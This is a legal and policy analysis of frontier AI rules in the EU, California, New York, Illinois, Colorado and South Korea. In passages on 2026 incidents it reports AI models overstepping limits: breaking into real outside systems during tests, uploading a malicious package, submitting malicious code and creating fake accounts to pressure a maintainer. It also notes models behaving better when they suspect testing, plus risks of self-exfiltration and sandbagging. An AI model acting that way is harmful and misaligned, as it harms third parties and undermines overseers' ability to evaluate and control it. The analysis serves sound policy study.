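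The EU avoids the circularity by using compute to decide which developers must notify the Commission and capability to settle doubtful cases. This works less well for a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because the Commission has to learn about it from someone other than the developer.

Developers have also discussed using pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures. Loss is available before a model is finished and, unlike compute, reflects improvements in algorithms. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the source of o1's gains, and Kaplan warns of drawbacks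 in basing a limit on it. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

Capability is a poor trigger under the criteria California has set for its review, because a developer cannot be sure of it before training and an outsider cannot check it without access to the model. Revenue is easier to verify, and release is easier still, since a company can hardly sell a model in secret. But a trigger based on release does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself.

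### When the developer is the only user

A laboratory that uses its own unreleased model is both developer and deployer. It trained the model, chose the task, set the permissions and employs the people who check the results, so nothing has to pass from a developer to a separate deployer. But the model has no customers, such as hospitals, who could complain or stop using it, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

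Laboratories now use their own models for much of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. A model used this way may help write the code that trains and monitors its successor, so a fault in the first model could spread to the second before anyone outside the laboratory had seen either.

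SB 53 covers internal use. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, including the risk of a model evading the company's oversight. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information. Illinois will also require regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

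The great strength of this duty is that it does not depend on release, but it requires little. SB 53 asks for a summary of "any assessment" and lets the developer decide in its own framework how and when to assess. A company that assessed its internal models once a year might have nothing new to report in three quarters out of four. The Act also leaves "internal use" undefined. Engineers who write code with a model are plainly using it internally, but it is less clear whether a company that only tests a model is using it. And if the company's best internal model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, no summary is due.

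Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk staff's, and to have them report incidents. Outsiders would learn more from this than from the summaries, but SB 53 does not require Anthropic to keep the arrangement or other companies to copy it.

### Unreleased models in the EU

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers internal models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception. On a narrow reading, a laboratory that never releases a model does not become its provider, and the model stays outside the Act however capable it is.

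The Commission reads the Act more broadly in its guidelines, where a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a laboratory's European job applicants would count, and an unreleased model that filters every request to a public chatbot probably would too.

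Other parts of the Act support the broad reading. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. The duty to reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from general-purpose models, covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Both provisions would be odd if the Act did not apply to a model until it had a customer. Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that these duties bind providers who intend to sell, and that early notice merely prepares the authorities for a release.

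The hardest case is a model that a laboratory uses every day to design the next model. This use is research, which favours the exclusion, but it may also be essential to the product that the laboratory sells a year later. The Commission's wording could cover this use, though "essential for providing a product" more naturally describes a model that helps run the product than one that helped create it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, companies could treat the same kind of internal model quite differently, depending on how cautious their lawyers are.

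### Tests that reached real systems

Several events in 2026 involved models in testing, where the release and internal-use rules are least certain. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal what they did.

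Anthropic had trained the models and was responsible for the tests, so both the models' recklessness and the configuration were its concern, and the usual argument over whether the developer or the deployer should have prevented the harm does not arise. Yet it is hard to find a duty in SB 53 that the incidents clearly triggered. The incident rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only if the incident caused injury or very large losses, or involved deception of the developer that materially raised catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold. Any assessment of the risk from Anthropic's tests would belong in its next summary only if testing counts as internal use.

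The companies whose systems the models entered were in a worse position, because SB 53, the statute written for dangerous AI, requires reports to the state but not to victims. Anthropic could owe them something under ordinary law on computer misuse or negligence, but not under SB 53.

In Europe the result could depend on whether the model was already on the EU market when it was tested. If it was not, Article 2(8) would probably exclude the test from the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic had meant to run a simulation. If the model was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would not apply, because it covers only testing done before a model is marketed.

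The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026, this time while operating another organisation's model. During a test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

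The institute was in effect the deployer, since it chose the task and the environment, but SB 53 has no category for such a party. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation is not deployment under the Act, so it did not require a release report from Anthropic. On an ordinary reading, it is not internal use either, because another organisation runs the model. The duty to report incidents is broader, covering any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, whoever was operating them. Anthropic would therefore have had to report a sufficiently serious incident at the institute, but would have depended on the institute to learn of it. The institute could have reported to California only as a member of the public.

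The institute's later experiments help to divide the responsibility. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Clearer instructions from the tester would therefore have done little good, and Anthropic was responsible for correcting the fault in the model. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The institute could have protected the maintainer, whatever the model's faults, by restricting the test's access to the internet.

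California's November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. More outside testers would then run powerful models before release, sometimes with safeguards off to find out what the models can do. A law that requires such tests should also assign responsibility for containing them and for notifying any third party whose project a model has attacked.

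## What frontier developers must do to build safely

Most safety-by-design duties for a developer above these thresholds apply between the start of training and the release of a model. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and hold the model back if they are not. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to publish its own safety rules, follow them and report on each new model.

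### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these broad duties into ten commitments with detailed measures. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, according to METR. Meta has declined and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

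CSET expects regulators to assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing should therefore make compliance easier to show, but may not protect a company whose tests turn out to be poor.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

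### From training to release in the EU

Suppose the laboratory in the triage example has signed the Code and is training its first model above the EU threshold. It must write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and decide which are acceptable. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans a release on 5 April, the deadline is 22 March. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

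In its framework, the company divides each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover models that only repeat textbook material, while a higher tier might cover models that help a biology graduate through steps that usually fail. The company must describe the safeguards each tier needs and include at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

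During training, the laboratory runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each doubling of training compute. A full assessment follows before release. It always covers four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers

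The laboratory also has to look for other systemic risks, such as dangers to critical infrastructure or public mental health, and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm.

The tests must measure what the model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it. A laboratory that asks dangerous questions and gets only refusals learns little, because an attacker might rephrase the questions or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Under the Code, testers therefore have to match the skill of likely attackers and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they work with the version with the fewest safeguards.

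Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as a suitable period for most evaluations. This includes time to design, run and analyse the tests. METR describes the period as a recommendation, so a laboratory could still argue that a particular test needed less time.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless either it is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that counts as safe under the Code, or the laboratory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the laboratory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

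The laboratory next estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" rather than a number. The laboratory compares the results with its tiers, leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. This is the Code's strictest rule, although the laboratory defines what is acceptable.

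If the model turns out to help biology graduates past the difficult steps, the laboratory could remove certain papers from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests, or at first sell access only to customers it has checked. It must then have testers try to defeat these safeguards. If they get past the filter in an afternoon, the laboratory needs a better filter or a different safeguard.

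Filters on an API can't prevent misuse by someone who has stolen the model's weights. The developer therefore sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out, including outsiders and its own staff. The Code also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. Typical measures are a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, and a check at least every six months on who has access. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

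The last document before release is a model report for the AI Office. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and describes the limits of the safeguards. It outlines how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

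The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to include the full test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them. Under the Code, the company can release the model once it has submitted its report, without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

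### Frameworks and transparency reports in three states

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the Act sets no minimum for what the approach has to achieve. A developer that explained why it uses no outside assessors might well satisfy the requirement on assessors.

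Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. Developers can provide this information in a "system card", which many companies already publish with each model.

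SB 53 does not separately require developers to test each model. METR, writing about near-identical wording in Illinois, reasons that a developer that must publish the results of the assessments in its framework must also carry out those assessments. That argument is convincing, but it applies only to assessments the developer chose to include in its framework.

Europe and California also differ in who can read the results. The EU model report is much more detailed than California's, but it goes to the AI Office, and the company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anyone can read California's report, including rivals and journalists who may notice that something is missing. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from it if they describe what they removed and why.

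New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but requires a more detailed framework, according to METR. It applies to developers who make their models available in New York, and firms that only use or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

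Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires transparency reports starting in 2027, a year before it requires a framework. During that year, large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though they should already have one because California requires it.

| Law | Main safety-by-design duties | Duties apply from | Enforcement from | Maximum penalty |
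|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Framework and transparency reports | 1 January 2026 | Same date | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | More detailed framework and transparency reports | 1 January 2027 | Same date | $1 million, then $3 million |
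| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency reports, then a framework and yearly audits | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Same dates | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

In all three states, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, and only the state attorney general can seek one. The amounts are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large one, would pay at most 0.2% of it for a single violation in California. By comparison, the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. A developer could commit several violations at once, and bad publicity may cost it more than the penalty, but the California penalty alone would not deter a company that expected a new model to earn billions.

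### Illinois's yearly audit

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to do so. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

The auditor does not have to check whether the models are safe, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these reviews "safety audits". Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, explains any important deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow its framework and to report on its models, but it sets no safety standard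 for the models themselves.

Suppose a framework allows the release of any model that correctly answers fewer than half of a set of questions about pathogens. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the score accurately and obeyed the limit. But if the questions are a poor measure of danger, or the limit should have been a tenth, the company can still pass the audit with a dangerous model.

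The same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section could therefore compare the company's public claims with its private test results. A company that called a model low-risk after its own tests showed the opposite should fail the audit.

It makes sense to start with procedure because researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, so an official certificate that a model is safe might reassure people more than it should. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. An auditor could still discover that a company skipped its own tests, which outsiders often cannot know.

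The bill also avoids a weakness of New York City's hiring law, under which employers could pay for a bias audit and keep a bad result private. It requires an Illinois developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year.

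### Rules that developers write for themselves

The main objection to the state laws is that developers largely write the standard they must meet. For example, one company might promise not to release a model that scores above 20% on a certain test unless a particular safeguard is in place, while another promises only to "consider the results of appropriate tests". If each then releases a model that scores 25% and lacks the safeguard, the first company faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California, while the second has probably complied with its framework. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording.

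A developer can also loosen its rules later. If it makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new version does not have to be as strict as the old one, and nobody in the state government has to approve it.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which bound it to stop if its models became too dangerous, whatever its rivals did. SB 53 was already in force, but it does not prevent developers from removing such commitments.

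In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

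The number of signatures does not prove that Anthropic's models became more dangerous, and such a varied group may have signed for different reasons. The February decision is better evidence about the law than about the company, because it shows that a developer can withdraw one of its most demanding promises while a statute making such promises binding is in force.

There is also a reasonable argument for withdrawing it. If a careful company pauses while less careful ones continue, the pause may achieve little except to let them take the lead. But this argument supports a rule that binds every leading developer, and none of the three state laws contains one.

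Anthropic signed the EU's Code, so it remains committed to stop developing, selling or using a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable, regardless of its current policy. Anthropic sets the criteria for that judgement but must justify them to the AI Office, and its framework must stay at least "state-of-the-art". The AI Office could object if the framework became clearly weaker than those of other developers.

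This protection could fail if all the leading companies relaxed their rules together. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so the industry's own practices help set the standard. Anyone judging whether one framework is weak will probably compare it with the others.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The best defence of the state laws is in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report that Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that legislatures may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check their claims. *The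 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, first outlined this approach to frontier AI.

On this view, regulators can learn from letting developers write their own frameworks. If five companies publish five ways of testing for biological risk, regulators can compare them and later require the best. A legislature that had written one test into law in 2025 might still be requiring it after newer models had made it obsolete. Even when a company loosens its framework, the public learns something, because the company has to publish the change and explain it.

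The argument depends on checking compliance, and SB 53 provides little means of doing so. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects employees who come forward and bans false statements, but a developer that quietly skips a test may never be noticed.

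*Trust but Verify* largely accepts that more is needed. It describes SB 53 as a first step and argues that California should strengthen the system for evaluating models. One of its authors now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives developers' reports, so they know the subject from their work but also have a stake in how the law develops.

The defence works better for the newer laws than for SB 53 alone. Illinois's auditors will be able to check whether a company did what it promised, but not whether the promise was good enough. The AI Office can examine both because it can test models itself and order changes. Among the four laws, its powers come closest to the verification the Carnegie report describes, if the Office uses them.

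### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of those powers. The requests asked leading developers, whom she did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories.

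*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The dispute could test how far the exclusion for research and testing extends, which matters for every safety duty before release. There is no sign yet of a fine.

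The AI Office may also lack the staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy group, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Reading even a long model report takes much less time than repeating its tests, so a small office will tend to rely on what companies tell it.

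Less is known about enforcement in California. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish yearly reports from January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised totals of incidents and employees' complaints. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

### Federal efforts to override state law

A valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. But JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the president's executive order on the subject does not itself override any state law, and that challenging one would require further action by a federal agency or a court. The article advises companies to assume in the near term that the California and New York requirements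 remain fully in effect.

The states have prepared for a federal standard. California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and the state can let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of its own. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that the other two states have no such condition. The condition would not protect the audits if Congress barred state frontier laws altogether.

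CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which feature in the three enacted laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A federal statute might therefore resemble SB 53 and require every large developer in the country to publish a framework. If it also barred stricter state rules, Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first audit began.

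## Divided duties in high-risk uses

The frontier laws place no duties on a hospital that uses a triage product. Laws on consequential uses of AI, such as medical triage, hiring and lending, cover more of the value chain, but each divides the duties differently. The EU's AI Act requires both the software firm and the hospital to reduce risks. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with one that mostly concerns notices and appeals. South Korea places duties on businesses that supply AI products and services, and few on a hospital that only uses such a product.

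### Building and using a triage product in the EU

For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives the provider duties about how it builds the system and the deployer duties about how it uses it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, a law firm's guide, lists the provider's duties article by article, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the deployer's. For the triage product, they work out roughly as follows:

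| Matter | Software firm (provider) | Hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Find, record and reduce risks throughout the product's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Follow the instructions, monitor the product, and stop using it if it poses a risk |
| Data | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing | Make sure the data its staff enter suit the product's purpose |
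| Human oversight | Design the product so that a person can understand and overrule it | Assign competent people with the authority to overrule it |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Write instructions that explain the product's limits | Warn the firm and the authorities of risks, and tell patients that AI helps decide their priority |
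| Check before use | Conformity assessment | Fundamental rights assessment, in some cases |

If the software firm suspects that its product underrates unusual heart attacks, it must test for this, reduce the problem where it can, and warn the hospital about any that remains. According to Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the firm's technical documentation must also state the product's accuracy for the particular groups it is meant for. If the product is right for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, the firm therefore cannot record only its overall accuracy of 93.5%.

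For hiring, credit and most other uses on the Act's Annex III list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector. Emergency triage is on the same list, but software that guides patient care is often a medical device as well. A provider whose system falls under both regimes follows the medical device procedure, which often involves an outside certifier. The triage firm may therefore face an independent check that the vendor of a hiring tool does not.

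The provider also decides whether its product is high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a specific recommendation influences the decision too much to qualify for this exemption. A tool that gives patients a triage rating would therefore be high-risk, while one that only retrieves a patient's past records might not be. Self-classification was a weakness of New York City's hiring law, but an EU provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can at least find and question the claim.

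The hospital needs more than a policy document to show human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, the events that require a second look, and a record of what happened. In the emergency department, a senior nurse on each shift might review every low rating for a patient with chest pain and record each time she overrules one. The Act requires reviewers to have "support" as well as competence, training and authority. A regulator could reasonably argue that 20 seconds per rating does not count as support, although the Act sets no minimum time.

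Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and some insurers. A public hospital would have to identify which patients the system could harm, how, and what staff would do about it. A private employer that uses a system to screen job applicants generally does not have to do this assessment, although a biased system could deny hundreds of people a job. The employer must still monitor the system and follow its instructions, but only the vendor has to check for bias in advance, and it must do so without having seen the employer's applicants.

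### The Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties do not yet apply. Nearly all the rules on listed uses, such as triage and hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. Duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

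The official reason for the delay is that standards bodies had fallen behind on the technical standards that set out how providers can comply, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Firms would have had to guess what level of accuracy was acceptable and might then have had to redo the work. This is a good reason to postpone conformity assessments but a weaker one to postpone the deployers' duties, because a hospital does not need a European standard to name a reviewer, keep its logs or compare some ratings with what the doctors found.

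The delay will last longer for some products. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and according to the Omnibus, a single unit is enough to qualify. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other hospitals for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, and most of those hospitals would be exempt too. A rival that launches in January 2028 has to comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

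The exemption gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. The exemption may matter less for products built on general models, because laboratories replace those models often. Moving the triage product to a new model would probably count as a significant change, but a long series of small updates might not.

Before the Omnibus, all providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Deployers still have the stricter duty to assign competent reviewers to high-risk systems. The Omnibus also allows hospitals and employers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias in a high-risk system, where strictly necessary and under tight safeguards. A hospital could use this to check whether the product rates some ethnic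 groups too low, though the provision does not require it to.

### Colorado's duties of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, came closer than any other US state law to the European division. It dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. As Razis explains, the Act placed a duty of care on both developers and deployers, which each could meet by completing a list of tasks. A bank that used a scoring tool would have run a risk management programme in line with a recognised standard, assessed the tool's impact before using it, and told customers about the tool. The vendor would have told the bank about known and reasonably foreseeable risks and the type of data behind the tool, and told the public what kinds of high-risk AI it sold.

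Supporters wanted companies to check for the risk of discrimination before it happened, because older civil rights laws mostly offer a remedy afterwards. They also wanted the duties to bind both developers and deployers, because bias can enter when a vendor trains a tool or when a bank applies it to customers.

Critics objected to the Act's cost and complexity. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and soon formed a group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in the state. Those people would have borne the costs, and the Act never operated long enough to test their prediction.

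The Act was to take effect on 30 June 2026. Before then x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block it. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined the company in a motion to delay enforcement, which the court granted on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 Act. The duties of care proved politically hard to keep, and because no company ever had to comply with them, Colorado's experience doesn't show whether they would have reduced discrimination.

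### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about access to work, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. To meet that test, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The test is much broader than New York City's.

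When a bank refuses a loan partly because of a score from a vendor's AI tool, the vendor must already have given the bank a description of the tool's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, the tool's known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The vendor must also tell the bank about important updates. The bank must already have posted a notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must explain the decision and the score's role in it, and tell the applicant how to find out more. The applicant can then correct a wrong income figure and ask for a human review.

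The Act defines this review well. The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not simply default to the tool's output. But the bank has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it could refuse when reviews are expensive.

The new law drops the duties of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It contains almost no safety-by-design duty, since no one has to test the tool for bias before using it. The law instead relies on rejected applicants to notice mistakes and complain. An applicant can spot a wrong income figure, but she cannot see that the tool rejects women more often than men with similar incomes. Colorado's privacy law fills part of this gap because it still requires some businesses to assess automated decisions.

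The change saves money mostly by removing work that could have prevented harm. Its defenders can reply that notices are cheaper, that a small lender can manage them, and that discrimination remains illegal even without a written assessment. Both chambers passed the bill by overwhelming majorities after years of negotiation between consumer groups and business.

The triage product would mostly fall outside the law. The law's main duties do not apply to hospitals covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to firms that handle patient data for those hospitals, or to medical devices under federal oversight. A hospital has to give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with fuller disclosures when AI helps decide who gets financial assistance. But if it uses AI to hire nurses, the ordinary rules apply.

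### Sharing fault in Colorado

SB 26-189 also requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed when someone sues over discrimination under the state's existing laws. If a rejected job applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, the employer's share is $60,000 and the vendor's is $40,000. The Act creates no new rule that would make either one pay the other's share, so the applicant might not collect the $40,000 if the vendor is bankrupt.

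A vendor is liable under this rule only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. For example, the vendor would owe nothing under the rule if the employer used a hiring tool to choose whom to lay off and the vendor had done none of these things for that use. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this limit as a significant change from the 2024 Act, which set out each party's duty of care but no method for dividing damages.

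The Act also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This protects deployers with little bargaining power, because a large vendor could otherwise require every small employer to cover the vendor's $40,000 as a condition of sale. The ban does not protect an employer that used the tool in a way the vendor never intended, as long as the vendor supplied the required documents. Both parties may still buy insurance.

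Enforcement of the notice and review duties looks weak by comparison. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct it before bringing one. The legislature provided $46,190 for the financial year in which the law starts, assuming the work would take less than half of one additional employee's time.

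The litigation could delay enforcement further. The April order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the same session. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's next request for an injunction, which the company had until 11 June to file. If the court has not ruled by January, the state will not yet be able to enforce the duties companies have.

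### South Korea's duties on suppliers

South Korea has had duties for high-impact AI in force since 22 January 2026. Article 34 of its AI Basic Act applies to any AI business operator that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it. The operator must:

- set up and run a risk management plan
- prepare a way to explain the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically possible
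- set up a plan to protect users
- have people manage and supervise the AI
- keep documents that show what it did to make the AI safe and reliable.

An operator must also check beforehand whether its AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm this. It should try to assess the effects on people's basic rights, but the Act does not strictly require an assessment.

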